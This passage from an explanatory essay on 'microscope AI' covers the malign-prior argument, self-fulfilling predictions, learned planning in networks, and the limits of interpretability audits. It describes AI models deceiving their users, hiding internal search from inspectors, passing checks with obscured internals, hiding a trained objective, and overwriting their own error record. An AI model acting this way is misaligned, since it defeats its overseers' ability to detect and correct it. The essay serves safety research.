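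Christiano thought a rival explanation could arise as follows:

1. A very short program produces a universe with simple laws. Life evolves there and eventually develops a civilization with goals of its own.
2. The civilization discovers that its universe is simple, which means that programs producing this universe have a high weight in the universal prior.
3. It works out which parts of its universe a short program would be likely to read out as its output, and controls what happens there.
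4. It simulates other universes, finds people who make important decisions with the universal prior, and outputs exactly the data those people observe.
5. When they reach a decision it cares about, it outputs something else to influence them.

Xu tried to estimate how long such a program would be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbors. He guessed that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read out one cell might take about 16 bytes, and gave 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He thought the data leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so the foreign universe would take up very little of any program that fits the data. These are guesses, and nobody knows whether a starting pattern of only 8 by 8 cells could lead to intelligent life.

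The rival may even be shorter than the intended explanation. The civilization cares only about predictions that affect important decisions, so the program doesn't have to single them out from everything else in the universe. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and the civilization can concentrate on people whose version of the prior favors its own universe. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand would be important enough. Each factor of a thousand corresponds to about 10 bits, so the two guesses together would shorten the rival by 30 to 40 bits.

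Suppose the intended explanation takes 500 bits and the rival takes 490. This 10-bit difference makes the rival's weight 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as large. As long as both predict all the data correctly, more observations don't change that ratio, and anyone checking the predictor's predictions will find no mistakes. When the two explanations first disagree, the predictor gives the rival's prediction a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 percent.

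Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then changes its behavior need not be longer than one that simply continues, because nobody has to write the change into the program. The inhabitants decide on it themselves, and their decisions follow from the laws and starting state that the program already contains.

### How many mistakes are possible?

The universal prior also puts a provable limit on the predictor's total error. Suppose we measure each mistake by how little probability the predictor gave to what happened, so that a probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits. If the intended program is correct and is 500 bits long, the predictor's mistakes can never total more than 500 bits, because the program always keeps its weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and the predictor can't give the true data a lower probability than that. It can therefore make at most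 50 mistakes of 10 bits each, however long it runs.

Commenters on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) disagreed about the value of such guarantees. One thought they were a good reason to trust a version of the prior with limits on program length and running time. Another replied that a program with goals could wait any length of time before making a false prediction.

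Fifty mistakes in a million predictions would be an excellent record for a weather service, which could learn from each mistake. But if an adversary could choose when the mistakes happened, they would be disastrous, because a single one might be enough to make people build a dangerous machine. The guarantee also assumes that the data don't depend on the predictions, so it no longer holds if people act on a prediction and change what they observe next.

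### Could the civilization control the output?

The detailed rebuttal *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the inhabitants could not carry out the third step. These arguments usually define programs as Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that compute on some tapes and write their output on another. The inhabitants exist on the work tapes and can't see what the machine writes on the output tape. In the rebuttal's example, the machine has 80 output instructions, and each could mean "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". That makes 3⁸⁰ possible sets of instructions, about 10³⁸, and the inhabitants' world contains no evidence of which set is correct.

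Christiano replied that a program is also very unlikely to read out a camera on Earth. The inhabitants don't need to know the right output channel, because they can send their message through many plausible channels at once. They only have to do better than people who installed a camera without thinking about Turing machines. He acknowledged that the camera has some advantage because it comes earlier in history, but thought the advantage was small.

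One participant in the debate roughly estimated how many bits each step would take. The best guesses for the malign civilization, from the emergence of life to the final deception, total 96 bits. A program that directly favors worlds where people use the universal prior for important decisions, without a civilization, would take about 30. If these guesses are right, the harmless direct program has 2⁶⁶ times the weight of the malign one. But the participant's total ranges overlap, at 47 to 277 bits for the civilization and 18 to 100 for the direct program. Each bit doubles or halves the ratio, and nobody knows how to measure these lengths.

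### What changes with limited computing power?

Hubinger gave two reasons why his verdict doesn't rule out microscope AI. First, the tools used to inspect the model during training might detect and prevent any such optimizer. Second, the argument concerns a limit that no computer can reach, because the universal prior is uncomputable. He thought that approximations a computer could run in a manageable time might be completely fine.

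Researchers have tried to penalize long computations with a "speed prior", which gives a program less weight the longer it runs. In a simple version, each doubling of the running time counts as one more bit of length. Suppose the rival is 10 bits shorter than the intended explanation but takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as long to run. The penalty adds 20 bits, which makes the rival effectively 10 bits longer, so its weight is 1/1,024 of the intended explanation's instead of 1,024 times as large. The rival would probably be very slow, because a civilization has to evolve, learn physics and simulate other universes before it can predict anything.

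The intended explanation is slow too if it simulates our universe from the beginning. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that limits on running time would usually rule out our universe as a hypothesis. The best remaining program would then be some shortcut, and we would have to find out whether it is safe. Xu also describes an argument by Hubinger that even fast programs could be malign. A fast program might solve a problem by searching for another program, and the one it finds might waste time on goals of its own.

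Some writers think the argument doesn't need the universal prior. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that a capable AI could become convinced, purely by reasoning, that someone is simulating it, and then act as the supposed simulators would want. The AI would have to prefer simple explanations, look specifically for theories of its own observations, and reason well enough about what other civilizations would do. David Matolcsi similarly writes in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction.

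This version could apply to a neural network only if it reasons about its own place in the universe. A network trained to predict blood tests has little reason to do this and no information about simulators. If a very capable model were trained on much of the world's text, its training data would include text about the argument.

### Where the debate stands

The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024) that the argument had never made sense, and asked whether its critics had overlooked a simple problem. One difficulty is that the universal prior contains only programs a computer can run, and no such program can compute the prior itself, so the civilization can't calculate exactly what its targets' predictor would predict. It has to use an approximation, which may contain simulated civilizations with even cruder approximations of their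 own. It is unclear whether the errors in this series stay small.

Wyeth had been skeptical because he thought reasoning from the universal prior was correct, so if it gave real weight to the possibility that someone was simulating us, we should too. Other researchers changed his mind by convincing him that Solomonoff induction mistakenly leaves out the assumption that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, the fact that its observations come from a robot rather than the inside of a star needs explaining, and a civilization that targets decision-makers provides an explanation. He compared this to arguing that God must exist because it would otherwise be surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock.

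He still saw many obstacles. The foreign universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, and have enough computing power for many simulations. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also becomes less likely each time an important moment passes without interference. If it predicts a 10 percent chance of interference at each such moment, then after 66 moments without interference its weight has been multiplied by 0.9⁶⁶, or about 1/1,000, which cancels the 10-bit advantage. Wei Dai had argued that the simulators could keep starting new simulations from the current state of the real world, so that their combined weight wouldn't fall. Wyeth disagreed, though he thought the fear of interference might last for years.

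Wyeth guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and wasn't sure whether the question matters for alignment. Xu had also written that the argument might not be relevant in the real world, though he noted that Christiano applied roughly the same one to neural networks. Another defender of the argument agreed that it was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. If a predictor contains hypotheses much smarter than it is, its designers are using their computing power badly and should want to fix this anyway.

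The online index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, of which Wyeth's is the latest. The arguments above show that accuracy on past data isn't enough to prove a predictor safe, but none establishes that a real training process would produce a malign predictor of this kind. Hubinger's verdict is reasonable by his own definition, but it is only a weak objection to microscope AI in practice unless someone shows that the problem persists with limited computing power.

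### Predictions that make themselves true

Another worry about perfect predictors is that a prediction can help cause the event it predicts if people hear it and react to it. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores this through a machine built to make accurate predictions. Its characters worry that the machine will manipulate people through self-fulfilling predictions, although nobody gave it any goal except accuracy.

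Suppose a weak bank has a 10 percent chance of failing this month. If a trusted predictor announces a probability above 50 percent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99 percent of the time. There are then two accurate announcements, 10 percent and 99 percent. With the logarithmic score from the hospital example, where higher is better, their average scores are:

| Announcement | Chance of failure after it | Average score |
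|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent | −0.33 |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | −0.06 |

A predictor that chose its announcements to get the best score would announce 99 percent, which would ruin the bank and make the prediction right almost every time. The fault lies in the training objective, because it is easier to predict the fate of a bank that is almost certain to fail than of one that might survive.

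Ordinary training is less likely to select the disaster, because it doesn't compare the two announcements. If the model starts by announcing 30 percent, the bank fails about one time in ten, and training moves the announcement down towards 10 percent. If it starts at 60 percent, customers panic, the bank nearly always fails, and training moves the announcement up towards 99 percent. A model could therefore learn a self-fulfilling prediction by accident, depending on where it started, but choosing one deliberately would require something more, such as an internal search for high scores.

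*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers self-fulfilling predictions when people deliberately use a predictor's outputs. A user would describe a situation to a language model and ask what text would follow, such as a paper on AI alignment that skilled researchers would write some years from now. The model's prediction could depend on what people will do after reading it, which is the same problem as in the bank example.

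The paper's larger concern is that the model might accurately predict something dangerous. If powerful AI systems are likely to exist by the date of the requested paper, the model may predict what one of them would write. If that system would be deceptive, a perfect prediction of its writing would be deceptive too, so a predictor with no goals of its own could still mislead people. The paper suggests describing situations in which a human is much more likely to have written the text.

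### If nobody acts on the outputs

These works discuss people who use predictions, so applying them to microscope AI takes some inference. When Hubinger judged outer alignment, he didn't consider whether it matters that people ignore the outputs.

Ignoring the predictor's outputs clearly helps with self-fulfilling predictions. If nobody hears its announcement about the bank, the chance of failure is 10 percent whatever it announces. Announcing 99 percent would then have an average score of −4.15, much worse than −0.33 for the correct 10 percent. Nobody would ask a model used as a microscope for a paper from the future, so it wouldn't write one in the style of a deceptive AI. Unheard predictions also can't change the data, so that problem doesn't affect the mathematical guarantee about mistakes.

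But people can still react to what researchers find inside the model. If researchers publish that a feature marks the bank as weak, customers may panic just as they would after an announcement, and the finding will then seem correct. This isn't manipulation, because training didn't select the feature for this effect, but the result for the bank is the same. The risk is greatest with knowledge about markets, elections and other things that, unlike proteins, depend on what people believe.

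The malign civilization also loses its simplest way to influence us, since a false prediction has no effect if nobody uses it. Xu noted that simulated agents have a clear motive to influence important decisions but not unimportant ones. He speculated that some might want to predict well for its own sake and might then try to make our universe more predictable. He wasn't sure that this would be malign.

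But the people reading a microscope do make important decisions, so the civilization could try to influence them through what they find. Commenters on Hubinger's 2019 post had already raised this kind of manipulation, though not in connection with the universal prior.

This would be harder than making a false prediction. The intended explanation contains our world, while its rival contains another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The two give the same outputs until those inhabitants choose to deceive, so testing their past predictions can't tell them apart. But a reader who understood the whole program would see the difference before any deception happened. A reader who understood only part of it might find the simulated version of our world, take it for the model's real knowledge, and miss the inhabitants controlling it. If those inhabitants had planted a false fact about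 a disease, a laboratory could still test it before anyone treated a patient.

A perfect predictor also may not make a good microscope. The shortest program that predicts a hospital's records might contain little more than the laws of physics, the starting state of the universe and the location of the hospital. A researcher who read it would learn a lot of physics but nothing directly about relapses, which would appear only after the program had simulated billions of years. As a commenter on Wyeth's post observed, most science outside particle physics consists of finding better approximations. A model with limited computing power has to learn approximations, such as a link between an old infection and a low level of some protein. The limits that make a malign civilization less likely could therefore also make a model worth reading.

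## Can a network model the world without optimizing?

A network on a real computer is unlikely to contain a simulated civilization, but training could still make it a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches for options that score well on some internal goal. Most of the proposals in Hubinger's 2020 overview allow for a mesa-optimizer and are meant to give it the right goal. Microscope AI is meant to avoid creating one. Developers use transparency tools to check whether the network is doing any optimization rather than just predictive modeling, and they halt training if they find any.

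Inspectors of a microscope need to know only whether the network searches, so they avoid several hard questions about goals. Inspectors of the maze agent would have to find out whether it heads for doors or for red objects, although both goals produce the same moves in every training maze. They would then have to show that it will keep the right goal in mazes nobody has tried, and that it isn't hiding another one. A model with no goal can't be hiding one, and it has no reason to behave well only until training ends. The drawback is that inspectors of a microscope have to stop training whenever they find search, even if the search is harmless.

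Hubinger saw two difficulties with this strategy. Optimizing may be inseparable from modeling in a network that predicts people who optimize. Even if the two can be separated in theory, the tools may find the optimization too late.

### Predicting a player who plans

Suppose developers train a network to predict the moves of strong chess players. The network receives a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. Training rewards it for matching the move the player chose.

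In one invented position, White can either safely win a pawn or give up a knight. If Black takes the knight, White checkmates. If Black declines it, White ends up two pawns ahead. If a pawn counts as 1 and checkmate as 100, the safe move is worth 1 whatever Black does, and the sacrifice is worth either 100 or 2. Black will choose the reply that leaves White with 2, which is still more than 1, so a strong player sacrifices the knight.

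A network that has learned only that strong players seldom give away knights will predict the wrong move. To predict the sacrifice, it has to reach the same result as the player's comparison. It may have seen many similar positions, but chess has far more positions than any network can memorize. At some point, the most efficient way to predict the result of the comparison may be to make the comparison. The network would then be searching through options for the one that scores highest on a standard represented inside it, which is how Hubinger and his colleagues defined an optimizer in 2019.

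Hubinger argued that a world model that can answer "what is the best action for agent A in state x" quite likely has to run some sort of optimization. Training on any record of people's decisions involves such questions. The hospital's model learns to predict each entry in a patient's record, including the treatments, so it repeatedly has to predict what a doctor would prescribe.

Hubinger wrote that developers could avoid this problem by excluding such questions, making sure the model estimates the answers without optimizing, or finding a way to make the optimization safe.

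The hospital could supply the treatments as given information and train the model to predict only test results and outcomes. The model would still learn what each treatment does to patients, but it would never have to work out what a doctor would choose. This approach should also suit data about proteins or the weather, which record no decisions. It can't work for chess games, or for a model trained on general text, because people write for a purpose.

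A network that estimates without optimizing relies on shortcuts. Doctors follow guidelines and habits, so a model can often predict a prescription by learning that patients with a certain infection usually get a certain drug. A chess network can learn that a knight near an exposed king often comes before checkmate. Such rules are easier for people to use than a long calculation. But they fail in unusual cases, and developers who want better predictions will be tempted to keep training until the network goes beyond these rules and starts optimizing.

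Making the optimization safe means letting the network search, as long as it uses the results only to predict. Inspectors then have to find out what each search is for, which is the kind of question the ban was supposed to avoid.

### Computing a plan and pursuing a goal

The chess network might compute a plan for White without trying to make White win, because its search would use the goal of the player it is predicting. Suppose 70 out of 100 strong players would find the sacrifice in the time they have. The network scores best by giving the sacrifice a probability of 0.7, even if its own search clearly ranks that move first. If developers trained it on a variant of chess in which players try to lose all their pieces, the same machinery would look for ways to lose them.

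A model pursues a goal of its own if it chooses its outputs for their effects. For example, it might report a false probability because it expects someone to act on that number. Such a model also computes plans, but it uses them to decide what to do.

For a fuller treatment of the problem, Hubinger referred readers to Abram Demski's *Partial Agency*, a sequence of six posts that began in 2019. It discusses systems that optimize through some channels of influence and ignore others. Demski's main example is a person who wants accurate beliefs. When a belief doesn't match reality, that person could remove the mismatch by changing either one, but changes only the belief. An AI that leaves its off switch alone would also be a partial agent, since it ignores one way of achieving its goal.

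In the opening post of *Partial Agency*, Demski gave a reason why training a predictor tends to discourage manipulation, such as issuing an alarming message that makes later data easier to predict. Each good answer to an easy question strengthens every part of the network that helped produce it, including parts that did nothing to make the question easy, which Demski compared to parasites. The part responsible for the manipulation gave a worse answer earlier and shares the later rewards, so parts that simply answer well tend to displace it. Reinforcement learning can avoid this because it tracks how earlier actions contribute to later rewards.

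Demski tentatively concluded that learning favors partial agency by default, because a system can learn only by repeating similar tasks and getting feedback on each. He had previously assumed that attempts to build partial agents would struggle against a strong pressure towards full agency.

This is encouraging for microscope AI, but Demski warned that it is not a direct argument against inner optimizers. Once a network contains one, all the rewards go to a single coherent structure, and rival parts lack the information to exploit its strategy. An inner optimizer could also answer each training question exactly as a predictor should while having quite different values.

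Wei Dai described such a case in the comments, where an inner optimizer's goal might be to minimize the number in the memory location that stores the network's error. It would answer questions well for a long time, but if it became capable enough, it might exploit a software flaw to overwrite the number. Another commenter said they would be very surprised to see this, because training is likely to produce goals that are simple and close to the input data. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain, which is much easier to represent than a concern for spreading their DNA. Wei Dai replied that with enough varied data and further training, a model that aimed to minimize the stored error would do better than one with a simpler goal.

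The danger in all these cases comes from pursuing a goal, so the ban needs to cover that. Hubinger's version also covers the harmless computation of plans. With this broader ban, inspectors don't have to decide whose goal a search serves, which could be difficult because a search that predicts someone's plan may look much like a search that makes one. The ban should also give an earlier warning, because a network could well start searching before it meets the conditions for deceptive alignment.

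The broad ban is a sensible precaution for a model of blood chemistry, which needs little search, but it might rule out every model of human writing that predicts people well. How soon that happens depends on how readily networks learn to plan.

### Planning in networks that play games

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a system close to the chess example and then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It combines a network that proposes moves with a separate program that searches through possible continuations, and the network learns to match the moves the search favors. The researchers removed the search program and kept the network, which has 109 million parameters and evaluates each position in a single pass. The network alone still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess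 site Lichess.

They started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve those, and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one, White offers a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate.

Leela stores separate information for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares mattered. They made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle in which Leela chose a different move. Then, using a technique called activation patching, they ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the information at one square in one layer with the corresponding information from the altered puzzle. If the replacement changed Leela's move, the square held information that the move depended on.

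The square where White's next move would end, such as the rook's square in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its contents in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers also tested the 61 squares that were neither the altered square nor the end of one of White's two moves. Replacing the contents of even the most sensitive of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent. A simple classifier that read Leela's internal values also predicted White's next move with 92 percent accuracy.

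Leela therefore represents a future move and relies on it. But the experiments followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares it with other lines, as an optimizer would. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles that reward looking ahead, and didn't claim that Leela does so in every position. A follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), reports that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. So finding look-ahead inside a network doesn't show how much it affects the network's choices.

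Researchers found something closer to a full search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's developers trained it by reinforcement learning and didn't program it to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how it does so.

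The network keeps several grids of numbers, with one number for each square of the puzzle, and each grid stands for a direction. A high number on a square in the "right" grid means the box will go right when it reaches that square. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace them. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

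To test this account, the researchers erased the contents of the 59 grids that seemed to hold the plan. The share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they erased the other 37 grids. They also rewrote the plan to point in a different direction, and the network followed the new direction about 88 percent of the time.

The Sokoban network fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer fairly well, since it develops alternative paths and selects among them. Because it is an agent that learned from rewards, it is weaker evidence about predictors, but it still gives inspectors an example of what a learned search can look like.

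### Planning in language models

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers changed the model's feature for "rabbit", both the final word and the words leading up to it changed. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the evidence places the plan at the line break, before the model starts the second line.

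*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines how this ability grows with model size. It argues that detecting a future word inside a model doesn't prove that the model planned it. If a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer can predict its later outputs even though the model does no planning. The paper therefore sets two conditions for planning. The internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

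Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it.

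The researchers used auxiliary networks to split the models' activity into features, and found that some represented the planned noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Raising them to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. The researchers generated 985 first lines and asked the models to complete the couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This meets the first condition. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did, so there was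 little sign that the models had prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that planning several words ahead was rare even in the largest of the five models.

They suggested a reason that is encouraging for microscope AI. While a model learns to predict text, it always receives the correct previous words. If it fails to foresee "accountant" and chooses "a", training corrects the word to "an" before the model predicts the next one, so its lack of planning does little harm to later predictions. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from its mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan. This remains a hypothesis, and the Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had already received further training to follow instructions.

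Predicting a future word is also far from comparing options against a goal. If inspectors counted every representation of a future word as optimization, they would have to halt the training of models that are small by the standards of 2026. If they required evidence that a model compares options, these results wouldn't trigger the ban. But Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improves with scale, and people would most want to learn from models much larger than the ones in that study.

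### Finding the search in time

Even with a clear definition, developers need to find a search before the model can hide it. Suppose their tools can recognize a search 500 training steps after it forms, and the model could learn to disguise it after 800. That leaves 300 steps to catch it. If developers check every 1,000 steps, they have a 30 percent chance of catching it, and if they check every 300 steps, they are certain to. If the model could disguise the search after only 400 steps, no schedule would help, because the search would be hidden before the tools could recognize it.

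Hubinger described this race when discussing another proposal, in which people periodically inspect a model with help from an earlier version of it. He thought the inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appeared. Even an overseer more capable than the model might fail, because hiding something could be easier than finding it. The tools would largely determine which side has the advantage.

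The auditing game measures how well those tools work. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a version in which one researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah wanted tools that find problems reliably rather than by luck.

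Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played the game with a language model in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that score chatbots' answers, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, using interpretability, tests of the model's behavior and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model inputs and read its answers, failed.

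This was much more realistic than mislabeled cats and dogs, because the researchers instilled the objective through training. But it is weak evidence about whether inspectors could enforce the ban. The successful teams had the training data as well as the network's internals, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. They were also looking for an objective that somebody had put there, whereas the inspectors of a microscope would have to recognize a search that nobody planted, perhaps at an early stage. The inspectors would also usually hope to conclude that there is no search. A closer test would mix altered networks with unaltered ones and count how often auditors wrongly call a network clean.

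### Can interpretability show that something is absent?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability can reliably detect deceptive AI, for reasons he gave in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Many people in AI safety, once including Nanda, had argued that a deceptive AI could fake its words much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda's post responded to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block the tricks people use to extract dangerous information.

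Nanda agreed that tests of behavior are unreliable but thought people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools make errors and miss features, especially when a network spreads one feature over many neurons. Researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't easily tell how much of it they have understood. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases alongside their cleaner structures. A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

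Nanda's most important point for microscope AI is that it is hard to prove a negative. Finding a deceptive circuit would be good evidence of deception, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of its absence, because the researchers may have missed it. He asked how much of a model they would need to understand to be confident, and whether 99 percent would be enough. Even the successful study of the Sokoban network fell well short of that. Taufeeque and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and the network's stored state had only 96 grids, but they still couldn't interpret 21 of them.

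One reply to Nanda proposed a way around the problem. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deceptive circuit in it. Another commenter agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the small pieces of a model they cover. Nanda disagreed with the proposal under the current meaning of "understand", because the understood part might still contain hidden information, for example in the exact strength of its features. He might accept the idea under a stricter definition, but his main concern was whether it was feasible. The idea suits microscope AI, since people want the readable version anyway, but it's far from practical.

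Others thought Nanda was asking for too much. One argued that researchers may only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next, which is easier than ruling it out. Another pointed to simple classifiers that had detected deception from a model's internal values with 95 to 99 percent accuracy. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if such classifiers exceeded 99 percent in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

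Another objection was that some dangers may be impossible to detect from behavior. If a safe model and a dangerous one give identical answers in every test, only their internals can distinguish them. Interpretability may therefore be necessary even if, as Nanda claims, it isn't sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also leaves open whether current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioral tests miss.

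Nanda recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. He also acknowledged that large numbers of AI researchers might achieve breakthroughs he couldn't foresee. By July 2025, he considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

The case against relying on interpretability alone is strong. It weakens the first step of microscope AI more than the second, because only the first requires proof that something, in this case optimization, is absent from the network. An optimizer that went undetected would still have fewer ways to do harm than one inside a working agent, since people don't act on the model's outputs.

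### Retraining until a model passes

Developers who halt training but still need a model will probably try again, and this makes the check less trustworthy.

Suppose that 80 percent of training runs produce an optimizer that the tools can detect, 10 percent produce one that they can't, and 10 percent produce a harmless model. The developers keep the first model in which the tools detect no optimizer.

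| Most runs they will try | Chance that no model passes | Chance of keeping a hidden optimizer | Chance of keeping a harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 51% | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 11% | 45% | 45% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The tools work equally well in every row. Any model that passes has an even chance of being a hidden optimizer, but developers who stop after one failure usually end up with no model. Those who keep trying will eventually get one, and half the time it will be dangerous. Each visible optimizer they throw away is also evidence that their training method tends to produce optimizers.

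The odds can get worse if the developers adjust their method after each failure. Some changes will make the network less likely to search, while others will only make its searches harder to see. Both kinds raise the pass rate, so developers who judge a change by the pass rate can't tell which kind they have made. In the example, a change that turned half of the visible optimizers into hidden ones would raise the pass rate from 20 to 60 percent, and five out of six passing models would then be dangerous.

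Training directly against the check applies this pressure at every step. Hubinger considered such training for other proposals because it might steer a model away from deception before any appears, and should produce more models that pass. But he warned that the model could overfit to the check, passing it with obscured internals while still breaking the rule the check is supposed to enforce.

Developers could reduce the problem by keeping a second set of tools that they never use to choose or adjust a training method. If these tools caught half of the hidden optimizers in the original example, their share of the passing models would fall from one half to one third. This works only if the second set can detect optimizers that the first set misses, and only until developers start retraining in response to the second set's results.

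## What did the idea change in interpretability research?

Interpretability was a small specialty in 2019, and several large AI companies now have teams working on it. Many of their researchers know the name "microscope AI", but that doesn't mean the proposal caused the growth. Better evidence would be that someone started a project, spent money or decided not to build an agent because of it. By that standard, Olah's wider research program had a large influence. The proposal to build microscopes instead of agents had hardly any, although medical researchers now learn from models by examining their internals.

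### A plan for a different kind of field

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah wanted machine learning researchers to design models more deliberately. He also wanted a large part of the field to do nothing but gather information about what models contain, for example by cataloging the circuits that appear in many networks. Hubinger added in a footnote that this would amount to using models as microscopes and could make microscope AI more practical.

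Like the OpenAI Microscope website, such a catalog would describe networks rather than the world. But it would let someone studying a medical model skip the circuits that every network has and concentrate on the ones that concern disease.

Career incentives were the main obstacle. Universities and companies hired people for their conference papers, and reviewers judged those papers by whether they set a benchmark record or, less often, proved a theorem. A paper that explains an existing network does neither. Olah hoped to solve this with Distill, an online journal he had helped found. It published explanations and visualizations as full articles, with the interactive diagrams that interpretability often needs, and it had the formal features of an academic journal so that employers would take its articles seriously.

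Olah thought interpretability would appeal to researchers without access to large computers, since only a few laboratories could train the largest models. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already trace circuits through brains or pathways through cells and know what evidence is needed to support claims about them. He expected them to find experiments on artificial networks much easier, and to find plenty of results that no one had published yet.

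Olah accepted the risk that the plan might also speed up the development of more powerful AI. If understanding a network proved a better way to improve it than automated trial and error, AI would advance faster, but developers would also have a reason to understand their models. He expected the benefit to alignment to outweigh the harm. If automated methods proved better, the plan would neither speed up AI nor give developers this reason to understand their models.

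Parts of the plan worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits the feature visualization articles in Distill and the circuits research that followed them with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. It also traces the field to earlier work outside Olah's group, including a 2014 study of what the image network AlexNet had learned. Distill went on hiatus in 2021.

Olah wanted researchers to have careers that didn't depend on benchmark scores, and they can now get academic credit for interpretability without setting records. They can also get it without discovering anything about the world. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that conferences accept papers for a new method alone, without evidence that it is useful for anything else. At a 2025 workshop on putting interpretability to practical use, 21.8 percent of the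 submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for failing to do so.

### The circuits work

*Zoom In*, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published in Distill in March 2020, put the plan into practice. It made three claims that other researchers could test:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
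3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

Microscope AI depends on the first two claims. If features had no meaning, nothing in the hospital's model would correspond to an infection. If circuits were unreadable, researchers might find the features for infection and relapse but couldn't tell how the model connects them. The third claim isn't required, but it would help people tell real patterns from accidents of one training run.

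One example is a detector that responds to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Image networks contain such detectors at many angles and use them to find the boundary between an object and its background. This works because cameras often focus on the object and leave the background blurred. Someone could learn this fact about photographs by studying the network, though photographers already know it.

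*Zoom In* also proposed a standard of evidence. Some researchers wanted to evaluate interpretability methods with benchmarks, and others with user tests. *Zoom In* suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Such predictions are feasible because circuits are small, but each claim then covers only a tiny part of the network. These experiments also test only whether people have understood the network. People could understand a circuit perfectly and still learn something false from it, as with the smile vector that made faces look more feminine.

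Not every computation has meaningful parts. Cryptographers designed SHA-256, a procedure that scrambles data for security, so that nobody could find useful patterns in it. But we have good reason to expect some readable structure in neural networks, because they learn from a world full of recurring things, such as trees and cars, and can often predict better by representing them. We can't infer from this how much of a network is readable.

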